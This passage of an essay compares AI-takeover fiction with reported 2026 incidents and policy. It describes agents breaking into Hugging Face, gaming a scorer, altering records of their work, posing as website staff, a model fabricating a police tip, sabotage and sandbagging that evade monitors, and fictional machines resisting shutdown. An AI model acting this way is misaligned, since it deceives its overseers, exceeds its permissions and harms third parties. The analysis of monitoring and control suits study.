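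### A trial run in space

Bakst can't find out whether people can live without Multivac until he has destroyed it. In James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), scientists try to find out whether people could switch a machine off before they rely on it. A computer network already runs much of the world's business. Near the start, it almost kills a survey team on the Moon. The team has asked for a ridge to be removed, and the network bombards the ridge with rocks because that is the quickest method available and nobody has told it that the people standing there matter.

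A more intelligent system would have the common sense to avoid such mistakes, but it might also resist being replaced or switched off. So Raymond Dyer and his colleagues install one on Janus, a space station away from Earth's networks. They call it Spartacus, give it an urge to survive, and then interfere with its power supply. Soldiers are on board to help them fight it.

Spartacus learns quickly. It protects its power supply, builds machines to repair the damage and later uses machines as weapons. The experiment turns into a war in which people die, and the humans can't regain control of the station by switching Spartacus off. The fighting ends when Spartacus works out that the creatures attacking it are thinking beings that also want to survive.

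The scientists fail to control Spartacus in the trial, but they do learn about it. If they had connected Spartacus directly to the Earth's network, they would have learned the same thing in a place they couldn't evacuate. Hogan's scientists also bring soldiers in case they lose, which nobody does before switching on Colossus.

Dyer's team gives Spartacus a survival instinct and then attacks it, so nobody can tell whether it would have fought if left alone. A single peaceful trial would not have shown that such machines are safe, either. If one in five would resist, one trial would miss the danger 80% of the time, and the scientists would need 14 separate trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures also apply only if a machine on a small station behaves like one in charge of a planet, which has far more to gain by resisting.

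### The Turing police

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), an international agency named after Alan Turing already registers AIs and limits how intelligent they may become. A hacker's recorded mind explains that every AI has something like a gun wired to its head, and that the Turing police will destroy one as soon as it tries to make itself smarter.

Wintermute, an AI that belongs to a rich and secretive family, wants to merge with a second AI, Neuromancer. It can't remove its own restraints, so it hires people to do it. One of them is Case, a hacker with damaged nerves. Wintermute pays to have the nerves repaired, but keeps control of him by having surgeons put sacs of poison in his blood vessels.

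Three police agents arrest Case at a resort in orbit, and one of them tells him that he is dealing with something like a demon. Their evidence is good and they have the right man, but Wintermute uses the resort's automatic equipment to kill all three before they can take him away.

In *Neuromancer*, the police assume they can control an AI by watching for signs that it is growing and then arresting its helpers. They act too late, and in a place where the suspect's employer, the AI Wintermute, controls the machinery. Wintermute's owner may not want the rules to work either. The woman in the owning family who had Wintermute built also gave it the urge to merge with another AI, so it isn't quite rebelling against its makers.

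A much simpler restraint holds until nearly the end. To complete the merger, someone has to speak a certain word to a terminal in the family's home, and Wintermute is built so that it can't know the word. Case and his companions have to carry out a long and bloody break-in to get one of the family to say it. This restraint works better than the police, but it depends on a few people not changing their minds, and Wintermute has plenty of time to influence them.

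### Help from Mars

In D. F. Jones's *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), nobody on Earth can defeat Colossus, the computer that has ruled for several years from the Isle of Wight. Forbin works for Colossus and has grown close to it, while his wife, Cleo, belongs to a secret resistance. Then a radio message from Mars offers the resistance a way to destroy the computer. Forbin turns against Colossus when it brutally punishes Cleo.

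Colossus breaks down after the conspirators feed it a mathematical problem that the Martians supplied. In the first novel, Forbin's programmers had tried to overload Colossus with a method of their own, which it could recognise. The new problem comes from minds that Colossus knows much less about. It also reaches Colossus with the help of a man it has learned to trust, which was not true of Forbin when he was its prisoner.

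The conspirators check that the weapon works but cannot check who is giving it to them. After they get rid of Colossus, the only power that might have defended the Earth, they learn that the Martians are coming. In a third novel, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians want a large share of the Earth's oxygen. Forbin has replaced a ruler he understood fairly well with one he didn't understand at all, and he ends up reviving the original Colossus to resist the Martians.

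### What the successful attempts have in common

| Method | What people assume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging Joe | He will answer a repairman truthfully | Works, because Joe gives his own address |
| Unplugging HAL | The ship can fly without HAL's mind | Works, after four deaths |
| Sabotaging Colossus from inside | It won't notice changes to a test program or to missiles | Fails, because it watches everyone who could do it |
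| False data ("Sam Hall") | Officials trust the file more than people | Works, and many innocent people suffer |
| Withheld data (*Vulcan's Hammer*) | A machine can't miss what it has never heard of | Fails, and people have to use force |
| Betraying its trust ("The Life and Times of Multivac") | It will let a friend near its weak point | Works, but the Congress doesn't cheer |
| A trial run (*The Two Faces of Tomorrow*) | A small test shows what a large system would do | People can't switch it off, but it makes peace |
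| Policing (*Neuromancer*) | Agents can act before the machine grows | Fails, because it kills the agents |
| Outside help (*The Fall of Colossus*) | The helpers have no plans of their own | Colossus falls, and the helpers invade |

When people win, the person most responsible usually has inside access or knowledge. Thornberg maintains Matilda, Bowman lives with HAL, Barris is a director of Unity, and a professional repairman catches Joe. The machine also tends to be in one place, like Joe in the Korlanovitches' house. Multivac is the exception, but Bakst finds one place that matters more than the rest.

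The first Colossus sits inside a single mountain, and its own designer is among the people plotting against it. They still lose, because it trusts none of them and can see nearly everything they do. In Sawyer's trilogy, the American government attacks Webmind but has no single place to aim at, and the people who know Webmind best side with the machine.

Trust makes the biggest difference in the stories where force is hopeless. Joe and Multivac both let an enemy approach because they judge him by what he says he wants. The insider also has to deceive nearly everyone else. Bakst can't tell Noreen what he is planning while Multivac may be listening, and Thornberg can't even tell his secretary. These plans therefore depend on one person's judgement, and nobody else can object or point out a mistake.

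Fiction probably exaggerates what one insider can do, because a novel about a single hero is easier to sell than one about six officials who each hold a key.

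## Which assumptions fit the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

Novelists decide what their machines can do, so a story is not evidence about how real machines will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued this in 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

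They treated the plot of the Terminator films as if it had once happened somewhere else, and wondered whether it would happen again. They didn't believe the films, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day nuclear war begins in them. Yudkowsky caught himself treating a novel the same way. In one discussion, somebody mentioned a Vernor Vinge character whose advanced technology had not made him very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character.

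A novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, rather than give a probability for each of several outcomes as a forecaster can. Every detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on five independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Writers also choose what is exciting. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly died out without warning wouldn't be much fun to watch.

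He also gives the usual defence of using stories, that science fiction writers have already thought about the future and starting again would be wasteful. He replies that people let remembered stories replace their own thinking. That is a good reason not to ask whether the future will be like *Colossus*, but a weaker reason not to learn from the book. A plot shows what a takeover would depend on, and readers can check each condition separately, since a story may be wrong about one and right about another.

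Five assumptions come up often in these stories: the machine is in one place, it disobeys because of its beliefs, it can't keep secrets, nobody can switch it off, and its opponent is a government.

### One machine in one place

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools as well as producing text. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study what the agents had done, two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

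*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a large group of agents working together, very unlike Colossus, the single computer in a mountain. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

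Roughly 95% of these agents were copies of one research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Samantha, in *Her*, talks to thousands of people at once, but she is a single character who knows about all of them. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had separate tasks and had to introduce themselves. When one discovered the message board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" They developed rules for sharing equipment, with words like VETO and STOP, but sometimes still came into conflict.

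One agent did much of the organising. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the main coordinators of the attack had ended, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The agents had also found little that helped them, which may also explain the drop, so it is hard to tell how much the coordinators mattered.

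The agents were more dangerous than their individual skill would suggest because there were so many of them. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. If the agents can send messages, the method soon spreads to the rest.

None of these systems came close to being all-knowing like Multivac, which has a file on everybody. They spent days trying to learn how OpenAI would score their test. They predicted that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, but the scorer didn't check for cheating.

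Stories about a single machine still correctly assume that it has to run somewhere. The agents mostly ran on systems that OpenAI managed, although they took over part of these. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing equipment. Wijk and his colleagues could not examine this, because OpenAI let them study only the agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face.

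The three researchers had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their account of why the agents acted depends more on Sol's reading.

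### Defiance from conviction

Colossus takes power to prevent war, and Golem XIV refuses to serve because war no longer interests it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were trying to pass a test. Each had to break into a program using one particular method, which could not work for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) confirms, in a shorter summary with the same title, that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack.

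The agents identified the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those on the message board at the time joined anyway. Some of their reasoning sounds like commitment to a cause, as with Heinlein's lunar rebels. They gave helping their "peers" as a reason, and a few risked failing their own tests to get information for the "collective". However, OpenAI had trained agents to work with other agents in certain cases, and one researcher thought they might simply have carried on doing so. The investigators had no opportunity to test this.

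Their dishonesty had the same narrow purpose. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records, an agent had altered the account of what it did, though only in small trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But a person who read an altered record would still be deceived.

A similar incident followed in October, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account of a report by the news site BleepingComputer. Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents the impossible task of getting the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then tried to get into private areas of Epoch AI's website, and some posed as its staff. Epoch AI runs the real mathematics test. When it gave the agents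 a way to message its employees, they sent 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

The fictional machines most like the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are Joe and the network that bombards a ridge in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, because both are only trying to do what people ask. Writers who gave their machines a philosophy made them more interesting but also made the danger look rarer than it is. A company can avoid building a machine that despises governments and still give its agents a task they can finish only by cheating.

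A machine without convictions is in one respect easier to deal with, because nobody has to change its mind about humanity and test designers can remove the impossible tasks. But people can't win its loyalty the way Caitlin wins Webmind's, and an agent that drops a harmful plan when its task ends may find another in the next task.

The evidence doesn't rule out that real models sometimes act on something like a principle. Wijk and his colleagues studied a single incident and did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The best evidence of a model acting on principle comes from tests in which it discovers a secret.

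### Machines that can't keep secrets

Joe tells people whatever they ask, and real models have a milder form of this fault. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's new Bing search chatbot to print its hidden instructions, which included a rule against revealing its code name, Sydney. Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities got ChatGPT to repeat more than 10,000 passages from its training text for about $200. Some of the passages contained people's contact details.

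Each model contained text that its makers wanted to keep private, and it came out because people found requests that worked, not because the model had decided that the public deserved to know. Companies have since made their models harder to trick. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting attempts to make it break its rules. But if one user in a million can get a secret out of a model that a hundred million people use, about a hundred people can get it.

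Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in May 2025, describes behaviour closer to whistleblowing. Testers put the model in invented situations where a user was doing something seriously wrong, gave it tools such as e-mail, and told it to act boldly. The model sometimes locked the user out of computer systems or wrote to journalists and the police. In one test it found falsified results from a drug trial and e-mailed the regulators.

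This looks more like conviction than anything the Hugging Face agents did, although the model acted partly because it was instructed to be bold. Anthropic warned customers to be careful with such instructions, because a model with incomplete or misleading information might accuse the wrong person, as happens to Joseph Manners, the innocent father in "All the Troubles of the World". Serious fraud is also rare, so most of such a model's reports could be false alarms, as with forecasts of murder.

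An AI's report may also be false. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, a Nigerian newspaper's list of incidents, describes an Anthropic model that made up an anonymous tip about a homicide in July 2026 and sent it to the Philadelphia police. If the list is accurate, the model revealed no secret. Leinster's logics can't lie, and few of the stories feature a machine that volunteers false information.

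OpenAI disclosed another kind of leak in November. Hindustan Times reports that one of the company's agents lost track of its earlier work after a reset and wrote programs that would secretly copy outgoing e-mail to someone with no right to it, but never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure of the cause, but thinks it may lie in how it trains models to protect users' information from prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads.

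Models have also kept secrets from the companies that run them. Agents at OpenAI had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. The agents didn't have to hide the boards well, because people read only a tiny part of what thousands of agents write.

The investigators could work out the agents' motives because such models write down their reasoning as they work, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The agents that altered records of their actions made little effort to alter this reasoning. HAL's lie about the antenna would have been much easier to catch if Mission Control could have read HAL's reasoning in the same way.

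OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. This makes its reasoning harder to use for monitoring. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and could sometimes commit sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide. It found no sign of Astra concealing messages inside ordinary text.

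OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. A model that hides its intentions better might also get fewer flags. But if the monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and Astra misbehaved just as often, they would be catching only 45% of Astra's. Such a large fall seems unlikely, so Astra probably does behave better, though poorer monitoring could explain part of the difference.

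OpenAI's own researchers had anticipated the problem. In 2025, according to Gizmodo, several of them, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before it writes anything (Fortune, 2026). Some safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

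The stories are therefore only half right. A model can give away a code name to a student while hiding a plan from the company's staff who are supposed to monitor it. Golem XIV is a better guide here than Joe or HAL because it lectured very openly while secretly rebuilding itself for years.

### Whether anyone can still switch them off

People cannot reach Colossus to shut it down, and shutting down Leinster's tank would do too much harm. OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their systems in 2026, and both paused some training and held back some releases.

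The best documented pause in training began in September, when a configuration error at OpenAI gave a research model limited access to the internet. The company took two and a half hours to stop the model, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). It then stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

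An agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. Epoch AI recorded 36,411 requests in three hours during the October incident. If about 40 agents sent them, each made about 300 an hour, so one agent would make about 760 in the two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The delay was much longer in July. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's difficulty was finding out that it needed to use the switch, while the stories are mostly about reaching it.

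During the pause, OpenAI ran a test similar to the trial run in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, telling teams of agents to try to escape from their test environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that agents got out, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and tightened its network. It found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors detecting them.

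This is better than Hogan's scientists managed, since nobody died and training stopped while the work went on. But finding flaws doesn't show how many remain. One way to estimate that is to have two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 10, and 5 are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, which suggests it found about half of all the flaws. The total would then be about 40. The two teams have found 25 of them, which leaves about 15. This estimate is probably too low, because flaws that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other.

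Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several more weaknesses on 22 October from a review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

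An eleven-day break in training mostly affects the company that takes it, but switching off a model that hospitals or banks rely on would affect all their patients or customers, and the owners of those institutions would have good reasons to object. Leinster's engineers ended up in this position by adding one convenient service after another. Some models can't be switched off at all, because their developers published them for anyone to download, as many do on Hugging Face, and can't recall the copies on computers all over the world.

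The people with the switch also have reasons not to use it. A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, and it decides for itself when the danger is over. According to Stan, some American lawmakers want to require kill switches. A law could ensure that a switch exists and that someone outside the company can order its use, but the order would come too late if nobody had noticed the agent.

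A United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In July, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents, but it could still stop them. The assumption in *Colossus* that people can't stop the AI doesn't fit 2026, mostly because no company had yet cut off its own access to its system.

### Governments and companies

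In most of the stories, a government owns the machine or tries to seize it. The US government builds Colossus, pays for Golem XIV and hunts Webmind. In 2026, the most capable models belonged to companies, and governments were trying to find out what the models had done. Three measures show how much power governments had.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | What can happen to a company that ignores it? |
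|---|---|---|
| The European Union's enforcement powers under its AI Act, from 2 August 2026 | Yes | A fine, or limits on selling the model in Europe |
| The White House accord of 29 September 2026 | No | Nothing, under the accord itself |
| The American and Chinese dialogue agreed in September 2026 | No, it is between the two governments | Nothing |

The European Union's powers are the strongest. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

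The Commission has used these powers slowly. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but her officials had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

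It isn't clear how far the law covers a model that is still being tested. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing. The official said the law would apply once a model escaped and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. This makes the law poorly suited to preventing accidents, because it takes effect after the model has escaped.

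In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was studying the companies' replies. The attack had happened almost five months earlier and lasted about two and a half days. Gibson's Turing police are also too slow, but they arrive while the machine's plan is still under way.

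The American government relied on promises from AI companies. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test.

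In December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the companies will still write the standards they have to meet.

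Trump's other steps were mostly about organisation and vocabulary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an executive order that requires officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and a new task force that has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities. The President in *Colossus* also announces his new machine with great confidence, but he has given it control of the country's missiles.

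Unlike the governments in Jones's novel, the United States and China took the important step of talking before either had handed its weapons to a machine. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In the novel, Washington and Moscow have no such channel when Colossus discovers Guardian.

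Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not take major military action by itself. This is the safeguard that the President in *Colossus* gives up. The agreement is only a statement, and neither country has explained how the other could check that it was being kept. Even if a general has to approve a computer's recommendation, he may add little to the decision if he has only thirty seconds to make it. The two countries also remain rivals, and Bessent said in the same interview that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

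The change of owner also affects secrecy. Mike reads the Authority's files to the rebels, and Haflinger's worm publishes what officials have hidden. In 2026, companies held many of the facts that governments wanted in their own records. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and his colleagues could examine and agreed the questions. It could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say the text notes every important removal. Virkkunen said that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

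## What the stories have done to government policy and to AI models

Two American presidents watched films about dangerous computers and later signed policies on similar subjects. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security in September 1984. Joe Biden saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* in 2023 and signed an executive order on AI that October. The evidence that the film influenced the policy is much stronger for Reagan than for Biden.

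Stories may also affect AI models directly, because the models learn from text that includes science fiction. In May 2026, Anthropic suggested that text about evil AI had led one of its Claude models to resort to blackmail in a test.

### *WarGames* and Reagan's question

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a machine at NORAD, the air-defence command, and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. The computer plays seriously and tries to launch real missiles. It stops only after it simulates many wars and finds that nobody wins.

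Lawrence Lasker, a co-writer of *WarGames*, had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged with Nancy Reagan to have the film shown at Camp David, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. The Reagans watched it there with some of their staff on 4 June, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press officer, remembers Mrs Reagan breaking the silence afterwards by asking whether it could really happen.

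The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reported that Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". According to the passages of Kaplan's book that MEL Magazine reprints, Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency. Latham then led the drafting of the directive, NSDD-145, and gave the NSA responsibility for securing the computers.

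The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), lists foreign nations, terrorists and criminals as threats and doesn't mention films or teenagers. The engineer in "Eddie" would have recognised its warning that unclassified facts can reveal secrets when someone combines enough of them.

Reagan's officials built on a directive on protecting telecommunications that President Carter had signed in 1977, and NSDD-145 continued some of its programmes. An early draft of the new directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), comes with a CIA routing sheet dated 7 September. According to the sheet, a National Security Council official had formed a small group to rewrite Carter's policy. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked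 from an NSA draft. In its note, the CIA called the addition of computers a significant change and the NSA's new role controversial.

Reagan's question about computers may explain why the group added them. But the NSA also had reason to want them included, since it would gain a good deal of power. *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, a CIA analysis, lists the powers the NSA's director would get, questions whether they were legally proper, and warns that they could affect private research into security.

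Congress was worried about computers too. GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive broadly matched what a House subcommittee had recommended. In the summer of 1983, the FBI also caught the 414s, young hackers from Milwaukee who had got into a computer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

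The film therefore probably prompted the president's interest, and perhaps sped up the work, but probably didn't shape what the directive contained. Vessey's inquiry connects the film to a specific question and answer, so the link is more than a coincidence. That evidence matters because Reagan watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights, and by chance alone would have seen one on almost any subject he later signed something about. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies towards the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. He says Reagan watched them mostly for entertainment, although this one stayed on his mind.

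Some of the credit also belongs to Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning the Defense Department about intruders for years without success. When Lasker consulted him about the script, Ware said that NORAD's computers were not as isolated as officials claimed, because some people left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. The film brought his warning to the president. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls it the "WarGames effect" when an expert uses a film to make people take a problem seriously.

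The film's influence on Congress is easier to show. Members watched clips of it at hearings and described it as a realistic picture of the threat, according to the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston in MEL Magazine. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal laws against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

Congress ended Latham's plan in 1987 by passing a bill from Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who didn't want a spy agency supervising ordinary Americans' computers. MEL Magazine reports that the committee that NSDD-145 called for never formed, but this is doubtful, because officials were issuing policies under the directive in October 1986, including the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986).

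### The Entity and Biden's executive order

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is the Entity, an AI that has escaped from its makers and spread through the world's networks. In the opening scenes it tricks a Russian submarine into sinking itself. It has broken into banks, armies and intelligence agencies. It can also fake any picture, recording or voice, so American intelligence officers are copying their records onto paper. It predicts what people will do and uses a human assassin to influence them. Governments race to find the two halves of a key that might let them control it. Ethan Hunt, an American agent, wants to destroy it because he trusts nobody with that much power, including his own government.

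In the sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity takes over the nuclear missiles of one country after another, though each government had hoped to own it. The governments in *Colossus*, by contrast, give a computer their missiles. Advisers urge the American president to strike the other nuclear powers before the Entity takes her missiles too, but she disconnects them instead. Hunt recovers the Entity's original code from the sunken submarine, and his team traps the Entity in a storage device as it flees to a bunker where it could survive the war.

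Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, is the source for the link between *Dead Reckoning* and Biden's policy. He watched the film with Biden at Camp David and told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in it. Reed said other things had also alarmed Biden, such as fake pictures of himself and software that can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech.

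Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included any that could escape human control through deception. That sounds like the Entity, but researchers had worried about this for years. Much of the rest of the order was about fraud, discrimination, privacy, jobs and the hiring of foreign experts.

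Officials had plenty of other reasons to act. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Biden had dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, seven companies made voluntary safety promises and the White House said it was already developing an executive order. Nobody has reported that Biden asked for anything new after watching the film. Reed's remark suggests at most that the film strengthened a worry Biden already had. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

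### Do stories shape AI policy more generally?

Researchers have looked for a wider pattern, mostly in manifestos and policy documents rather than films. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts. The first is from MIRI, a research institute that expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it. The second is by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The third is from DAIR, an institute concerned with the harm AI already does to poor and marginalised people.

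Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each text makes one kind of future seem natural and so narrows the policies that governments are likely to consider. MIRI's vision leads to an off switch and international control, and Andreessen's to deregulation. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't measure whether any of the texts changed a law. Among the larger studies they summarise, one found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Another, of 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act, found that different groups described the technology in conflicting ways.

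A famous story can also help people dismiss a danger, because anyone who mentions the danger sounds as if they have been watching too many films. Andreessen, for example, associates his critics with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. When Reagan described the plot of *WarGames*, his advisers had to suppress smirks, according to MEL Magazine.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) says that narratives affect how people design, use and regulate AI, and that science fiction may be one reason they talk so much about machines with general intelligence. But Rehak leaves fictional narratives out of his study. To show that a film changed policy, researchers would need to compare officials who had seen it with similar officials who hadn't, or trace a request like Reagan's through the records.

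### *Colossus* in 2026

*Colossus* found new admirers in 2026, as AI companies reported that their agents had escaped from tests. In *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (CrimeReads, 2 December 2026), Keith Roysdon connects the film with the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Roysdon is struck by a brief shot of a boy in the crowd wearing a T-shirt with the computer's logo on it, a sign that somebody is making money from the computer before it has finished taking over.

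Other writers drew closer parallels. O'Keefe's *Weather Watch*, a column in a California weekly, compared Forbin and his confident team to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, because both promise great benefits while warning of what might happen. In October, *We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970* (2026), a blog post by Thanks for that, Jim, suggested that the film might turn out to be the most prophetic ever made. Joubert's *AI* (2026), a letter to the Arizona Daily Star, asked why a fiction writer had seen the problem when programmers and scientists had not. Some had, including Wiener and Good, who both wrote about it before the film came out.

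The novel was less well received. Speculiction (2026) judged much of it derivative and its characters weak, but admired the ending, in which Jones follows his idea to its conclusion instead of rescuing anyone. Will Smith has been attached to a remake of the film since 2010, but it has not been made. According to *You Probably Haven't Seen This 1970s Sci-Fi Masterpiece* (2026), AI is developing so quickly that a new version might feel outdated by the time it was finished.

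None of these few essays and letters shows that the film changed a policy. The parallels in them are also imperfect, since as of 2026 no company or government had given an AI control of nuclear weapons.

### How a story could teach a model to resist

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which includes news, textbooks, arguments on internet forums and a great deal of fiction. Suppose the text has 100 passages in which an AI learns that somebody is about to switch it off, and in 70 of them the AI fights back. A model that predicts these passages well will give resistance a probability of about 70% when it is given a similar opening. This prediction is based on how such passages usually continue and doesn't require the model to have any wish to survive.

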